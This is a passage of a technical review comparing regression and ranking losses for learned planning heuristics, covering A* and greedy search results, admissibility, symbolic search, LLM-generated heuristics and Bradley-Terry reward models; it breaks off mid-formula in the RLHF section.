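Regression has one target, h\*, whereas many functions give the same order. For greedy search, any increasing function of a perfect ranking is also a perfect ranking. A\* allows less freedom, but adding a constant to every estimate, for example, doesn't change the order in which it expands states. Chrestien and colleagues conjecture that the larger set of solutions makes ranking the easier task. They couldn't prove this, partly because h\* itself may not be a perfect ranking when there are ties.

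They also object that regression usually trains only on states along a plan. In the tree above, a network could have zero regression loss and still give X1, which is off the plan, an estimate of 0.5. Greedy search would then expand X1, and every state below it with an estimate under 2, before expanding P1. The ranking loss penalizes this error without using X1's true distance, since it requires only that X1 be labeled as off the plan. It can treat dead ends in the same way.

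Their third argument is statistical. Ranking trains on pairs of states, and n states give roughly n²/2 pairs. The error bounds they use shrink as the number of training examples grows, so, ignoring logarithms, the excess error falls in proportion to 1/n for ranking and 1/√n for regression. But these bounds assume independent examples, and pairs that share a state are not independent. Chrestien and colleagues therefore call the rates illustrative.

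Ranking also has a drawback, since the scores no longer estimate how far away the goal is. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* gives the example of a navigation app, whose users want to know the travel time as well as which way to turn.

### Results on eight domains

Chrestien and colleagues compared the losses on eight domains, using the same network for every loss within a domain. Sokoban, mazes with teleports, and sliding tiles have grid states. For each of these three, they trained on 20,000 problems and tested on 200 problems of each size, including some larger or harder than those in training. They trained the Sokoban network on puzzles with three boxes and tested it on puzzles with up to seven. For the other five domains, they used STRIPS-HGN, a graph neural network for planning tasks, and randomly divided the problems into training, validation and test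 sets. They allowed five seconds per problem in these tests.

The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. "Path only" is a ranking loss that they added as a control.

| | A\*: regression | A\*: path only | A\*: full ranking | Greedy: regression | Greedy: path only | Greedy: full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spanner | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
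| Elevators | 36 | 75 | 91 | 76 | 79 | 85 |
| Sokoban, 3 boxes | 97 | 96 | 99 | 95 | 94 | 100 |
| Sokoban, 6 boxes | 51 | 59 | 76 | 51 | 56 | 71 |
| Mazes, 60 × 60 | 32 | 35 | 49 | 34 | 36 | 48 |
| Sliding tiles, 7 × 7 | 32 | 36 | 39 | 32 | 35 | 36 |
| Average of all 16 test sets | 68 | 74 | 80 | 72 | 74 | 78 |

With A\*, the ranking loss designed for A\* beat regression on all 16 test sets. With greedy search, the ranking loss designed for greedy search beat regression on 12 and tied on four easy ones, where regression solved at least 89% of the problems. Chrestien and colleagues write that ranking was "always better", which is slightly too strong given these ties.

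A\* could perform much worse with the ranking loss designed for greedy search than with its own. In the largest mazes, it solved 37% with the greedy loss and 49% with the A\* loss. In Spanner, the greedy loss raised its average number of expansions from 55 to 546. The A\* loss worked well in greedy search, as the theorem for equal action costs would suggest. In Elevators, greedy search solved 92% of problems with the A\* loss and 85% with the greedy loss.

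Much of the most striking gap, 91% against 36% in Elevators, comes from using A\*. Switching the regression heuristic from A\* to greedy search raised its result from 36% to 76% and cut its average expansions from 657 to 115. Switching loses no guarantee of an optimal plan, because A\* can't guarantee one with an inaccurate learned heuristic. The Elevators test set was also small, with about 20 problems, although Chrestien and colleagues ran the experiment three times and the results varied by only a few points.

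A ranking loss may reduce this weakness of A\* because it can produce very large estimates. The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between two states' estimates widens, so nothing keeps the estimates on the same scale as g. In the grid example, they ranged from −192 to 192 for a plan of 8 steps. When h is that large, A\* behaves much like greedy search. With the path-only loss in Elevators, A\* and greedy search expanded similar numbers of states, 52 and 43 on average. Chrestien and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

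### Order or extra states?

Regression trains on distances and the full ranking loss trains on order, but the ranking loss also includes states one action away from the plan, which regression leaves out. Ranking might therefore perform better just because it trains on more states.

The path-only loss helps to separate these effects. It uses the same states as regression but only requires each state on the plan to have a lower estimate than the one before, so the training target changes from distances to order. The full loss then adds the states beside the plan.

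For greedy search, the average over the 16 test sets rises by 1.8 percentage points in the first step and by 3.8 in the second, which adds the states beside the plan. Those states therefore account for about two thirds of the improvement. For A\*, the two steps add 6.4 and 5.4 points, but over half of the 6.4 comes from Elevators and Spanner, where regression did much better in greedy search than in A\*. With either search, most of the improvement in Sokoban with six boxes and in the largest mazes came from the states beside the plan.

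The comparison is imperfect because the path-only loss doesn't exactly match either of the full losses. It orders states that the search never has to compare, and it leaves out g.

Another loss in the same experiment suggests that adding the neighboring states is not enough. This loss, from earlier work by Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, also used states one action away from the plan. It required the lowest estimate among a state's successors to be at least 1 below the state's own estimate, and it kept estimates on the plan between h\* and 2h\*. On average it solved 72% of the problems with A\* and 73% with greedy search, where it barely improved on regression. A wrong successor can satisfy its main condition just as the right one can, because the condition, unlike the full ranking loss, doesn't require the right successor to rank ahead of the others.

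### Fewer comparisons with an optimal ranking

The number of pairs in a perfect ranking grows quickly with the length of the plan, because each new state on the plan has to beat everything left over from earlier expansions. If every state has b successors and the plan has n steps, there are

(b − 1)·(n² + n)/2

pairs. For b = 10 and n = 50, that is 11,475.

Hao and colleagues reduce this number by adding a requirement. In what they call an optimal ranking, each state on the plan must rank ahead of its siblings (the other states its parent generates) and also ahead of its parent. The remaining comparisons follow from these. In the small tree, P2 ranks ahead of P1 and P1 ranks ahead of X1, so P2 ranks ahead of X1 without a separate comparison. The method uses b pairs per step, or b·n in total (500 in the example), so the number grows in proportion to the length of the plan instead of its square.

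The estimates of 50 for P1 and 70 for P2 form a perfect ranking but not an optimal one, because an optimal ranking must also place P2 ahead of its parent, P1. This requirement rules out some heuristics that would have worked, but it allows a much smaller training set.

Hao and colleagues train a network to compare two states. Two identical copies of the network each turn one state into a list of numbers, and the program subtracts one list from the other. A final unit takes a weighted sum of the differences, and the sign of that sum determines which state ranks first. Because the last step is only a weighted sum, the program can calculate a single score for each state after training and sort the open list by it. Without these scores, it would have to run the network for several comparisons every time it added a state.

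Greedy search with an optimal ranking provably returns an optimal plan if all actions cost 1. The paper that proved this left extending the method to other costs as an open question.

### Tests on much larger tasks

Hao and colleagues tested this method on the ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 90 test tasks in each. They trained only on small tasks that a planner could solve optimally, while the test tasks came in three sizes. They tried each training method with two networks, STRIPS-HGN and the newer GOOSE, and gave greedy search 30 minutes per task. The table shows the average number of tasks solved over three runs.

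| Network and training | Easy (300) | Medium (300) | Hard (300) | All (900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE, regression | 252 | 77 | 16 | 345 |
| GOOSE, perfect ranking | 258 | 111 | 20 | 389 |
| GOOSE, optimal ranking | 266 | 137 | 18 | 421 |
| STRIPS-HGN, regression | 201 | 32 | 0 | 233 |
| STRIPS-HGN, perfect ranking | 107 | 4 | 0 | 111 |
| STRIPS-HGN, optimal ranking | 254 | 52 | 1 | 307 |

With GOOSE, both kinds of ranking beat regression, and more than three quarters of the improvement came from the medium tasks. The improvement was also uneven across domains. The optimal ranking solved 76 more tasks than regression, including 27 in Spanner and 21 in Blocksworld, but it solved the same number as regression in Ferry, Miconic, Rovers and Floortile.

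The classical FF heuristic solved 430 tasks without training, more than any of the learned models. Search with the optimal ranking usually expanded fewer states and found better plans than search with FF, but running a neural network on each state takes time. A heuristic can therefore order states better and still solve fewer tasks within the time limit.

With STRIPS-HGN, the perfect ranking solved less than half as many tasks as regression did. Training failed to converge in Blocksworld and Ferry, and Hao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the slow network and the much larger number of pairs. They also note that Chrestien and colleagues used an improved version of STRIPS-HGN and different problems.

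These experiments don't show how much of the improvement is due to ranking itself. As before, regression used only states on the plan, while both ranking methods also used states beside it, and neither ranking method was tested without those extra states.

### A test in which regression did better

*On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* reports the opposite result. It compares its own regression models, also based on STRIPS-HGN, with the published code of Chrestien and colleagues, run with the greedy ranking loss. The test tasks were larger than the training tasks, and greedy search could evaluate at most 10,000 states per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

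| | FF | Plain regression | Regression starting from FF | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 38 | 70 | 24 |
| Ferry | 82 | 1 | 1 | 61 |
| Visitall | 86 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Gripper | 96 | 19 | 36 | failed to run |

They concluded that regression was better overall. But their main comparison gave regression an advantage, because the regression models learned a correction to the FF heuristic, while the ranking model had to learn everything from the training plans. Plain regression, without the FF heuristic, is a fairer comparison. It also beat ranking in Blocksworld, but its results there varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

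Ranking's failure in Visitall, where a robot has to visit every cell of a grid, is harder to dismiss. It solved none of the tasks, though plain regression solved them all. Ranking did far better in Ferry, where the regression models had failed to learn a useful estimate. In Gripper the ranking code ran out of memory even with 512 gigabytes, so we can't tell from that domain which kind of training is better.

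The same paper objects that Chrestien and colleagues trained and tested on problems of about the same difficulty. This is true of their experiments in the five domains where they used STRIPS-HGN, but not of those in Sokoban or the mazes. Together, the three studies suggest that the perfect-ranking loss works poorly when STRIPS-HGN is used on tasks larger than those it was trained on. Hao and colleagues' results with GOOSE show that ranking doesn't always have this problem.

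### Ranking the actions in one state

A program that acts without searching needs even less information, because at each step it only has to choose among the actions available in the current state. It never compares states from different parts of the problem. Mangannavar, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Based Action Ranking for Planning*, trained a system called GABAR to rank these actions directly. They argue that such a ranking has to be consistent only within each state, not across the whole problem as a value function must be. After training on small problems, GABAR solved much larger ones more often than the value-function methods they compared it with.

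In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of accurate predictions that lead to bad choices. They trained networks to predict Q-values. In planning, an action's Q-value is the cost of the best plan that begins with it, so a program can act by choosing the action with the lowest Q-value. The training data came from optimal plans and included costs only for the actions the planner had taken.

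One of their networks predicted this cost with an average error of 0.54, but its predictions for the other actions differed from that prediction by only 0.71 on average. It often gave every action the same value, so the choice was nearly random. In Blocksworld, this policy stopped being reliable at 5 blocks, while one that estimated the value of each successor state handled up to 52.

To correct this, they kept the regression loss for the planner's action and added a penalty for every other action a whose predicted cost was too low:

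max(0, h\*(s) + 1 − Q(s, a))

The penalty is zero once the other action's predicted cost is at least 1 above the true cost of the planner's action. This margin may make some predicted costs wrong, because several actions can be equally good. But one optimal action still has the lowest value, which is enough for a good policy.

| | Error for the planner's action | Average difference from other actions | Largest Blocksworld size |
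|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 0.54 | 0.71 | 5 |
| With the penalty | 0.70 | 4.69 | 54 |

The policy became far better even though the predictions became slightly less accurate. With the two other network designs tested, the penalty also made the predictions for the planner's action more accurate. On competition tasks from seven domains, with one minute per task, the corrected policy solved 58% on average, compared with 27% for the policy based on state values and 55% for the classical planner LAMA. Part of its advantage was speed, since it can score all actions at once without generating the successor states. But it also did better in tests that limited only the number of actions, so its choices must have improved too.

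This method combines regression and ranking. The network still learns a distance for the planner's action, and the penalty adds the ordering that the distances alone didn't provide. As in the experiments of Chrestien and colleagues, it helped to train the network with information about the options the plan had not taken.

### Good local order without good global values

Regression can also teach a network to rank actions well. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, the program trains a Q-function by squared error, using data from its own weighted A\* searches. The paper then uses the trained function either to take the best-looking action at each step or to guide another weighted A\* search. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in six of the ten competition domains.

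| | Best action at each step | Weighted A\* |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 79 |
| Spanner | 100 | 27 |
| Transport | 73 | 57 |
| Satellite | 61 | 33 |
| Floortile | 20 | 28 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 32 |

Search solved fewer tasks here in eight of the ten domains, although it usually helps to recover from mistakes. One reason is the large number of actions. The hardest Childsnack task has more than 46 million in its first state, and the search was limited to 10,000 expansions or one hour.

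The other reason they give is that the Q-function was much better at ordering the actions in one state than at giving comparable values to distant states. The network processes a state together with all its available actions, which helps it compare those actions. Nothing in this design ensures that a score of −40 means the same in two different states. The values were good enough for an almost perfect search on the training problems, but on larger problems they became unreliable sooner than the ordering of actions did. Weighted A\* has to compare states from all over the open list, so unreliable values harm it much more than a policy that looks only at the current state.

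On 1,000 Sokoban puzzles with four boxes, the same size as the training problems, the policy alone solved 681, while weighted A\* solved all of them with an average of 207 expansions. Which states a function must rank correctly therefore depends on whether the program will search, and a function that ranks the next action correctly may still rank an open list badly.

In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) extend action ranking to domains absent from the network's training data. They argue that local rankings suit this task especially well because distances to the goal have no common scale across domains. Their system takes a description of the domain that doesn't depend on the names of actions and facts, and learns to predict which action a planner would choose.

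After training on seven domains, the model solved an average of 22.6% of the test tasks in an eighth, compared with 3.3% for random actions. A version without explicit information on how one action enables another solved only 0.6%, although it ranked actions in the same way. The gain over that version therefore came from this information and not from ranking. The experiments didn't include a value function trained on the same data, so the argument about the scale of distances remains untested.

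## When the right order is not enough

Greedy search uses only the order of its estimates, because it always picks the state with the lowest one. Other programs add an estimate to the cost so far, average several estimates, or use one to prove that no lower-cost plan exists, so they also depend on the values. In these programs, two heuristics that rank every state identically can still lead to different choices.

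### Adding the cost so far

Suppose every action costs 0.5 and A\* has two states on its open list.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far, g | 6 | 1 |
| True distance, h\* | 2 | 7.5 |
| Score with h\* | 8 | 8.5 |
| Score with h\*/10 | 6.2 | 1.75 |

With h\*, A\* picks state 1, which lies on a plan of cost 8. Dividing every estimate by 10 still leaves state 1 with a lower h than state 2 (0.2 against 0.75). But the difference in g is now larger than the difference in h, so A\* picks state 2.

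A\* still returns the plan of cost 8, because h\*/10 never overestimates, but it expands more states first. On the best route through state 2, a state with path cost g has a score of g + (8.5 − g)/10. This score is below 8 for 14 states, and A\* must expand them all before it can accept the goal. With h\*, it expands none of them. Even reducing h\* by 10% adds five expansions, and halving it adds 13.

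*Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* proves a general version of this for heuristics that are zero only at goals and consistent, which means that no action lowers the estimate by more than the action's cost. If we multiply such a heuristic by a factor below 1 and then reduce the factor, A\* still expands every state it did before and may expand more. At a factor of zero, A\* expands every non-goal state it can reach for less than the cost of an optimal plan.

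A\* therefore depends on the differences between estimates, not just on their order.

### Averaging over chance

So far, each action has led to one known state. When the result depends on chance, as with a robot whose wheels may slip, a program usually compares actions by the average value of their possible results.

Suppose one action leads to a state worth 5, and another leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 9. The gamble is worth 4.5 on average, so the sure 5 is better. Squaring the values keeps the three states in the same order, at 0, 25 and 81, but the gamble's average becomes 40.5, which is better than the sure 25. The only changes that preserve the choice between every possible pair of gambles are multiplying all values by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each.

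A ranking loss doesn't determine the spacing between scores, so a program can't safely average them. Numerically accurate estimates are more useful here. Suppose a sure option is worth 5 and a gamble is worth 4.5 on average. If the estimate of each outcome is within 0.2 of its true value, the program will estimate the sure option at 4.8 or more and the gamble at 4.7 or less, so it will choose correctly.

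### Unequal action costs

Greedy search ignores the cost so far, so it can return a suboptimal plan even with the perfect heuristic. Chrestien and colleagues give a five-state example with start A and goal E.

| Route | Cost of each action | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → E | 8, 3 | 11 |
| A → C → D → E | 2, 4, 4 | 10 |

The true distance to the goal is 3 from B and 8 from C. Greedy search therefore expands B and returns the plan that costs 11. If the action from A to B cost 1,000 instead, greedy search would return a plan of cost 1,003.

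Greedy search would take the cheaper route if we set h to 2 for C and 1 for D and left B at 3. But suppose another search begins at a new state F, from which B costs 1 to reach and C costs 2. The best plan from F goes through B and costs 4, but greedy search with the new estimates goes through C and finds a plan that costs 10. The best order of B and C depends on where the search began, so one fixed estimate per state can't rank them correctly for both starts. A\* with h\* finds the cheapest plan from both starts because it adds g to the estimate.

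### Proving that a plan is optimal

Suppose A\* has found a plan of cost 8, and the only other state on the open list has a g of 3 and a heuristic estimate of 6. If the heuristic is admissible, every plan through that state costs at least 9, so the plan of cost 8 is optimal. If the 6 is only a ranking score, the true distance might be 4, which would give a plan of cost 7, even if the scores put all the states in the correct order.

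Occasional overestimates do limited damage. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, proved that the plan A\* returns costs at most

C\* + the largest overestimate on an optimal path

provided that A\* can expand a state again after finding a cheaper way to reach it. The argument is the same as for admissible heuristics, except that the state waiting on the optimal path can now score above C\* by as much as its own overestimate. Overestimates elsewhere don't raise the limit. However, a program doesn't know in advance which states lie on an optimal path, so it has to avoid overestimating everywhere.

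Futuhi and Sturtevant tried to train networks that do this, using pattern databases for the Rubik's Cube. Each network assigns a probability to every possible distance. Suppose the true distance is 8 and the network assigns it a probability of 60%. The standard loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 40% is on 7 or on 9. Their loss gives partial credit for probability on distances that are too low. In its simplest setting, its main term is 0.05 if the 40% is on 7 and 0.51 if it is on 9. A second term, with a small weight, rewards probability on the exact distance.

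They compared the networks with compressed tables of about the same size, between 2 and 4 megabytes. These tables store only the lowest value in each group of states, so they never overestimate.

| Pieces in the table | 8 corners | 7 edges | 6 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the full table | 8.76 | 8.51 | 7.65 |
| Average, standard loss | 8.76 | 8.44 | 7.46 |
| Average, new loss | 8.76 | 7.45 | 6.92 |
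| Average, compressed table | 6.84 | 6.83 | 6.68 |
| States overestimated, standard loss | 0.2% | 1.4% | 9% |
| States overestimated, new loss | 0.00003% | 0.002% | 0.009% |

The new loss made overestimates much rarer for the two edge tables, but it also lowered their average estimate. It did not lower the average for the corners, and a search with the corner network generated fewer than half as many states as one with the compressed table.

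Futuhi and Sturtevant call the corner network fully admissible, but the overestimation rate they report corresponds to about 26 of the table's 88 million states, and the rate for the seven edges to about 10,000. That is too many for a proof of optimality. A program could check every entry of such a table and correct the exceptions, but it can't do this for problems that are too large to list. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) reports that its calibrated networks needed 71.1% fewer expansions than a blind search and did not make the plans worse, but this too is evidence from tests and not a guarantee.

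A more reliable approach lets a program choose only among heuristics that are admissible by design. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), language models write programs that decide how to simplify a task, and standard methods then compute an admissible heuristic from the simplified versions. A bad choice makes the search slower, but the plan is still optimal.

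*LeanPlan* allows almost any heuristic, as long as a proof comes with it. A language-model agent writes both in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The agent has to prove two things:

1. The estimate is 0 in every goal state.
2. No action lowers the estimate by more than the action's cost.

Any plan from a state s brings the estimate from h(s) down to 0, so it must cost at least h(s). The heuristic therefore never overestimates.

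For the elevator domain, Miconic, the agent produced the formula 2W + R + F. W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number on board, and F is the number of other floors where someone has to get on or off. Suppose the elevator is on floor 1, one passenger on floor 3 and another on floor 5 want to go to floor 1, and a third, already on board, wants to go to floor 4. The estimate is 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, but the best plan takes nine actions: four moves, two boardings and three exits. The formula doesn't count the return to floor 1 because F excludes the elevator's current floor. A move lowers F by at most 1, and a boarding or exit lowers 2W + R by exactly 1, so no action lowers the estimate by more than 1.

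With five minutes per task, this planner solved 281 of the 900 test tasks from the 2023 competition. Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221. In three new domains that were not public before the experiment, this planner solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. Much of the lead in the competition domains came from Spanner, where the heuristic detects when too few spanners are left to finish the job. Without Spanner, the totals were 209 and 191. Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten competition domains. Writing a heuristic and its proof took the agent about 70 minutes and cost 17 dollars per domain on average.

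### The time it takes to compute an estimate

Search time depends on both the number of expansions and how long each one takes. A search with 1,000 expansions of 10 milliseconds each takes 10 seconds, while one with 50,000 expansions of 0.1 milliseconds each takes 5 seconds. The heuristic used in the second search may therefore solve the task sooner even if it is worse by every measure of error and order.

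The FF heuristic, for example, finds a plan for a simplified task in which actions never undo anything, and returns that plan's cost. A related heuristic, h⁺, returns the lowest cost of any such plan, which takes much longer to compute. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, tested both in greedy search on 720 tasks from eight domains, with up to 30 minutes per task. The search solved 350 tasks with FF and 214 with h⁺.

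They also tested a rewritten version of FF that computes the same values faster. It solved 352 tasks. The gain is tiny, but nobody could have predicted it from any measure of error or order, because the two versions give identical estimates.

A heuristic can also be too simple. With an extremely fast blind heuristic, the search ran out of memory on 550 tasks and out of time on only 8. With the additive heuristic, the strongest of the 19 existing heuristics in the comparison, it ran out of time on 314 tasks and out of memory on 4. The best balance between speed and guidance depends on the domain. In Rovers, Corrêa and colleagues found that FF usually led to fewer expansions than their heuristics written by DeepSeek R1, but the DeepSeek heuristics were quicker to compute and solved 32 tasks, compared with 28 for FF.

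### Searching through whole sets of states

Symbolic search expands whole sets of states at once. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a network of yes-or-no tests that determines whether a state belongs to the set. The work depends mostly on the size of the diagrams, and a smaller set can need a larger diagram. Speck, Geißer and Mattmüller proved in *When Perfect Is Not Good Enough* (2020) that even h\* can therefore increase the work exponentially.

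The example has n pairs of switches. A plan first sets each of the 2n switches on or off, one at a time. The last action then reaches the goal only if at least one pair has both switches on. Without a heuristic, the search keeps every combination of switch settings, so the diagram only has to test the 2n + 2 facts that record how far the plan has got, and none of the switches.

The perfect heuristic removes the dead ends, which are the combinations without a complete pair. The set gets smaller, but the diagram now has to test whether any pair is complete. If it tests the first switch of every pair before the second switch of any, it has to distinguish all 2ⁿ combinations of first switches.

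| Pairs | States, no heuristic | States, h\* | Diagram nodes, no heuristic | Diagram nodes, h\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 37 | 8 | 22 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 989,527 | 22 | 2,068 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 42 | 2,097,192 |

The table describes the last set that the search expands before it reaches the goal. The exponential growth depends on the order of the tests. If the diagram tested the two switches of each pair one after the other, it would need only 2n extra nodes. But a good order is very hard to find in advance, and for some sets no order gives a small diagram. Speck and colleagues also proved the opposite for other tasks, where h\* exponentially reduces the work of symbolic search.

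In practice, the perfect heuristic, h\*, reduced the total size of the expanded diagrams to 13% of the original on average across 35 planning domains, and increased it in only one. Half of h\* ranks all states in the same order, but it increased the total by 14% on average and multiplied it by 5.4 in one domain. The number of states the search had to expand never rose in these tests, so an ordinary A\* search would have benefited from the same heuristic.

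Some heuristics suit symbolic search better than others. *Operator-Potential Heuristics for Symbolic Search* (2022) uses heuristics for which a program can calculate in advance how much each action will change the estimate. This makes them easy to combine with operations on whole sets of states, and the method set a new state of the art in optimal symbolic planning.

### A few pairs can decide a search

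A measure of order that averages over all pairs of states can also miss errors that matter to the search. Suppose a greedy search has 100 states on its open list, and only the one closest to the goal leads there quickly.

- Heuristic A ranks the closest state last and the other 99 correctly. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, so Kendall's τ is 0.96. The search expands 99 states before the right one.
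- Heuristic B ranks the closest state first and the other 99 in reverse order. Now 4,851 pairs are wrong and τ is −0.96, but the search takes the right state immediately.

The rank correlation that Wilt and Ruml used is an average of this kind, so it can't show whether the errors fall on the pairs that matter.

Hill climbing is even more sensitive to individual errors. It keeps no open list and moves only to a successor with a lower estimate, so it fails as soon as it reaches a non-goal state with no such successor. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) give an example from Blocksworld in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*. Block 1 stands on block 2, block 3 stands on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3, which takes six actions. A heuristic written by the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the starting state an estimate of 4 and both of its successors 5, so hill climbing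 stopped before its first move.

The successors really are 5 actions from the goal, so only the estimate for the starting state was wrong. The heuristic added 2 for blocks that obstruct each other, but only after the robot had picked up one of them. The corrected version also adds 2 at the start, so the estimate falls from 6 to 5 with the first action. Lowering the estimates for both successors to 3 would also have allowed that move, but would have made the heuristic less accurate.

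### Choosing a heuristic by the search it produces

Developers can run searches with many heuristics and keep the one that performs best, instead of training for accuracy or order. This automatically takes evaluation time into account, gives the most weight to the comparisons that affect the search, and needs no labels. Language models have made the approach practical because they can write many different heuristics as code at low cost.

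Corrêa and colleagues used a simple version. They gave a language model the description of a domain, two training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The model wrote 25 heuristics in Python. The researchers ran greedy search with each one on the training tasks and kept the heuristic that solved the most, breaking ties by speed. With DeepSeek R1, this cost less than a dollar per domain. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) had language models write heuristics in Rust for individual problems involving numbers, including some that are hard to express in the standard planning language.

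Gestrin and Seipp evolved heuristics that work in any domain. A language model rewrites an existing heuristic, and their program compiles the result and runs it on 100 training tasks. An archive groups the heuristics by speed and by how many states the search evaluates, and keeps the best one in each group. Slow but well-informed heuristics then don't compete directly with fast and crude ones, and both kinds can serve as starting points for later versions.

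Pereira and colleagues replaced the score with a test that a heuristic passes or fails. Starting from the initial state of a training task, a program follows every path on which the estimate keeps falling. If it finds a state with no better successor, it sends that state to the language model, which writes a new version of the heuristic. The heuristic passes if the program finds no such state in any training task within the time limit.

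| | Heuristics compared or corrected | Test tasks solved | Best result for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | 25 per domain | 373 of 720 | 371, trained model |
| Tuisov and colleagues | written for single problems | 247 of 360 | 217, best single existing planner |
| Gestrin and Seipp | up to 320 per run | 368 of 720 | 352, existing heuristic |
| Pereira and colleagues | 3.4 per domain on average | 623 of 900 | 573, best of 25 heuristics |

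The rows are not comparable because the tasks and time limits differ. In the study by Tuisov and colleagues, a combination of six existing methods did even better, solving 295 tasks, but its designers had picked those methods for their performance on the same problems.

The last row compares two ways of using the same language model. Pereira and colleagues solved 623 of the 900 tasks with hill climbing, while the best of 25 heuristics solved 573 with greedy search and 430 with hill climbing. When they kept the correction loop but told the model only which task had failed and how many states the search had expanded, hill climbing solved 412. Much of the gain therefore came from showing the model exactly which state had caused the failure. *LeanPlan* solved 281 of the same tasks with the same time limit. The two planners differ in other ways, but the gap gives some idea of how much harder it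 is to guarantee an optimal plan.

Selecting a heuristic by performance introduces a new proxy, because performance is measured on training tasks that are usually much smaller than the tasks the heuristic must solve later. The scoring rule also affects which heuristic is selected. Gestrin and Seipp based a quarter of the score on solving a task at all and three quarters on solving it quickly. A solution within one second earned a full point, and one just before the time limit earned 0.25.

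The heuristic with the highest training score, 0.64, solved 306 of the 720 test tasks, fewer than FF. The heuristic that solved 368 came from one of the 18 main runs, none of which produced a training score above 0.606. The heuristic that scored 0.64 was very fast, and on the test tasks it ran out of memory 358 times and out of time only 7 times. It probably scored well in training because the training tasks were small enough for speed to make up for poor guidance. In some later runs, busier machines also lowered the training scores.

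The 368 figure is probably also a little too high. Gestrin and Seipp singled out this heuristic because it did best on the test tasks, and picking the highest of several results favors lucky ones, as in the optimizer's curse. Its lead over the best existing heuristic was only 16 tasks.

The test that Pereira and colleagues used carried over better to large tasks. Only one of 2,700 runs on test tasks ended in a state with no better successor, but about 830 runs reached the time limit, and some of those might have got stuck with more time.

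A proof of admissibility doesn't remove the need for good training tasks. A heuristic that always returns zero is admissible but useless, so *LeanPlan* also requires each heuristic to solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion does, with fewer total expansions on the tasks that both solve. The proofs may rely on assumptions about the tasks in a domain, as long as every training task satisfies them. In Cisterns, one of the new domains, three test tasks violated these assumptions, so the planner did not use the domain's heuristic on them. Scorpion solved one of the three.

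## Reward models: accurate scores and poor training results

Nobody can write a formula for how good a language model's answer is, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. They use its scores to choose among finished answers, or to train the language model to write answers that score higher. This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

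### Training on comparisons

The training data usually consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links these labels to scores. It assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

where r(y) is the score of answer y. An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88%. Training minimizes

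loss = Σ log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

This is the same logistic loss that Chrestien and colleagues used to rank states, except that a higher score is now better.

The loss depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, so it can teach the spacing between scores as well as their order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that with enough comparisons the learned scores approach the true ones, apart from an added constant. The proof assumes, among other things, that annotators' disagreements follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A public leaderboard that uses the same formula has 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models, but an answer in a preference dataset usually appears in just one comparison, so the network has to infer its score from similar answers.

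Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of labelled pairs that it puts in the right order. If there are no ties, Kendall's τ is 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives a τ of 0.5. Accuracy therefore measures only order, and a pair ranked correctly by a score margin of 0.001 counts as much as one ranked correctly by a margin of 10.

### Where the order is enough

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score r. Applying any strictly increasing function f to the scores keeps them in the same order, so the same answer wins. Greedy search's choices also stay the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for best-of-n.

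Sun and colleagues build on this property, which they call order consistency. If only the order matters, a simpler method may be enough. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer had won or lost its comparison, without showing it the competing answer. They then used the classifier's output as the score. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators, which let them vary the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%.

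The classifiers generally picked better answers, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing answers to different prompts also helped, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality, because larger differences in quality are easier to label correctly.

Sun and colleagues judged every reward model by best-of-500 sampling, partly because training a language model for each of the 12,000 runs would have cost too much. Their experiments support order consistency for choosing among finished answers but didn't test whether it is enough for training.

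### Where the spacing matters

RLHF usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π₀. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. The best possible model is

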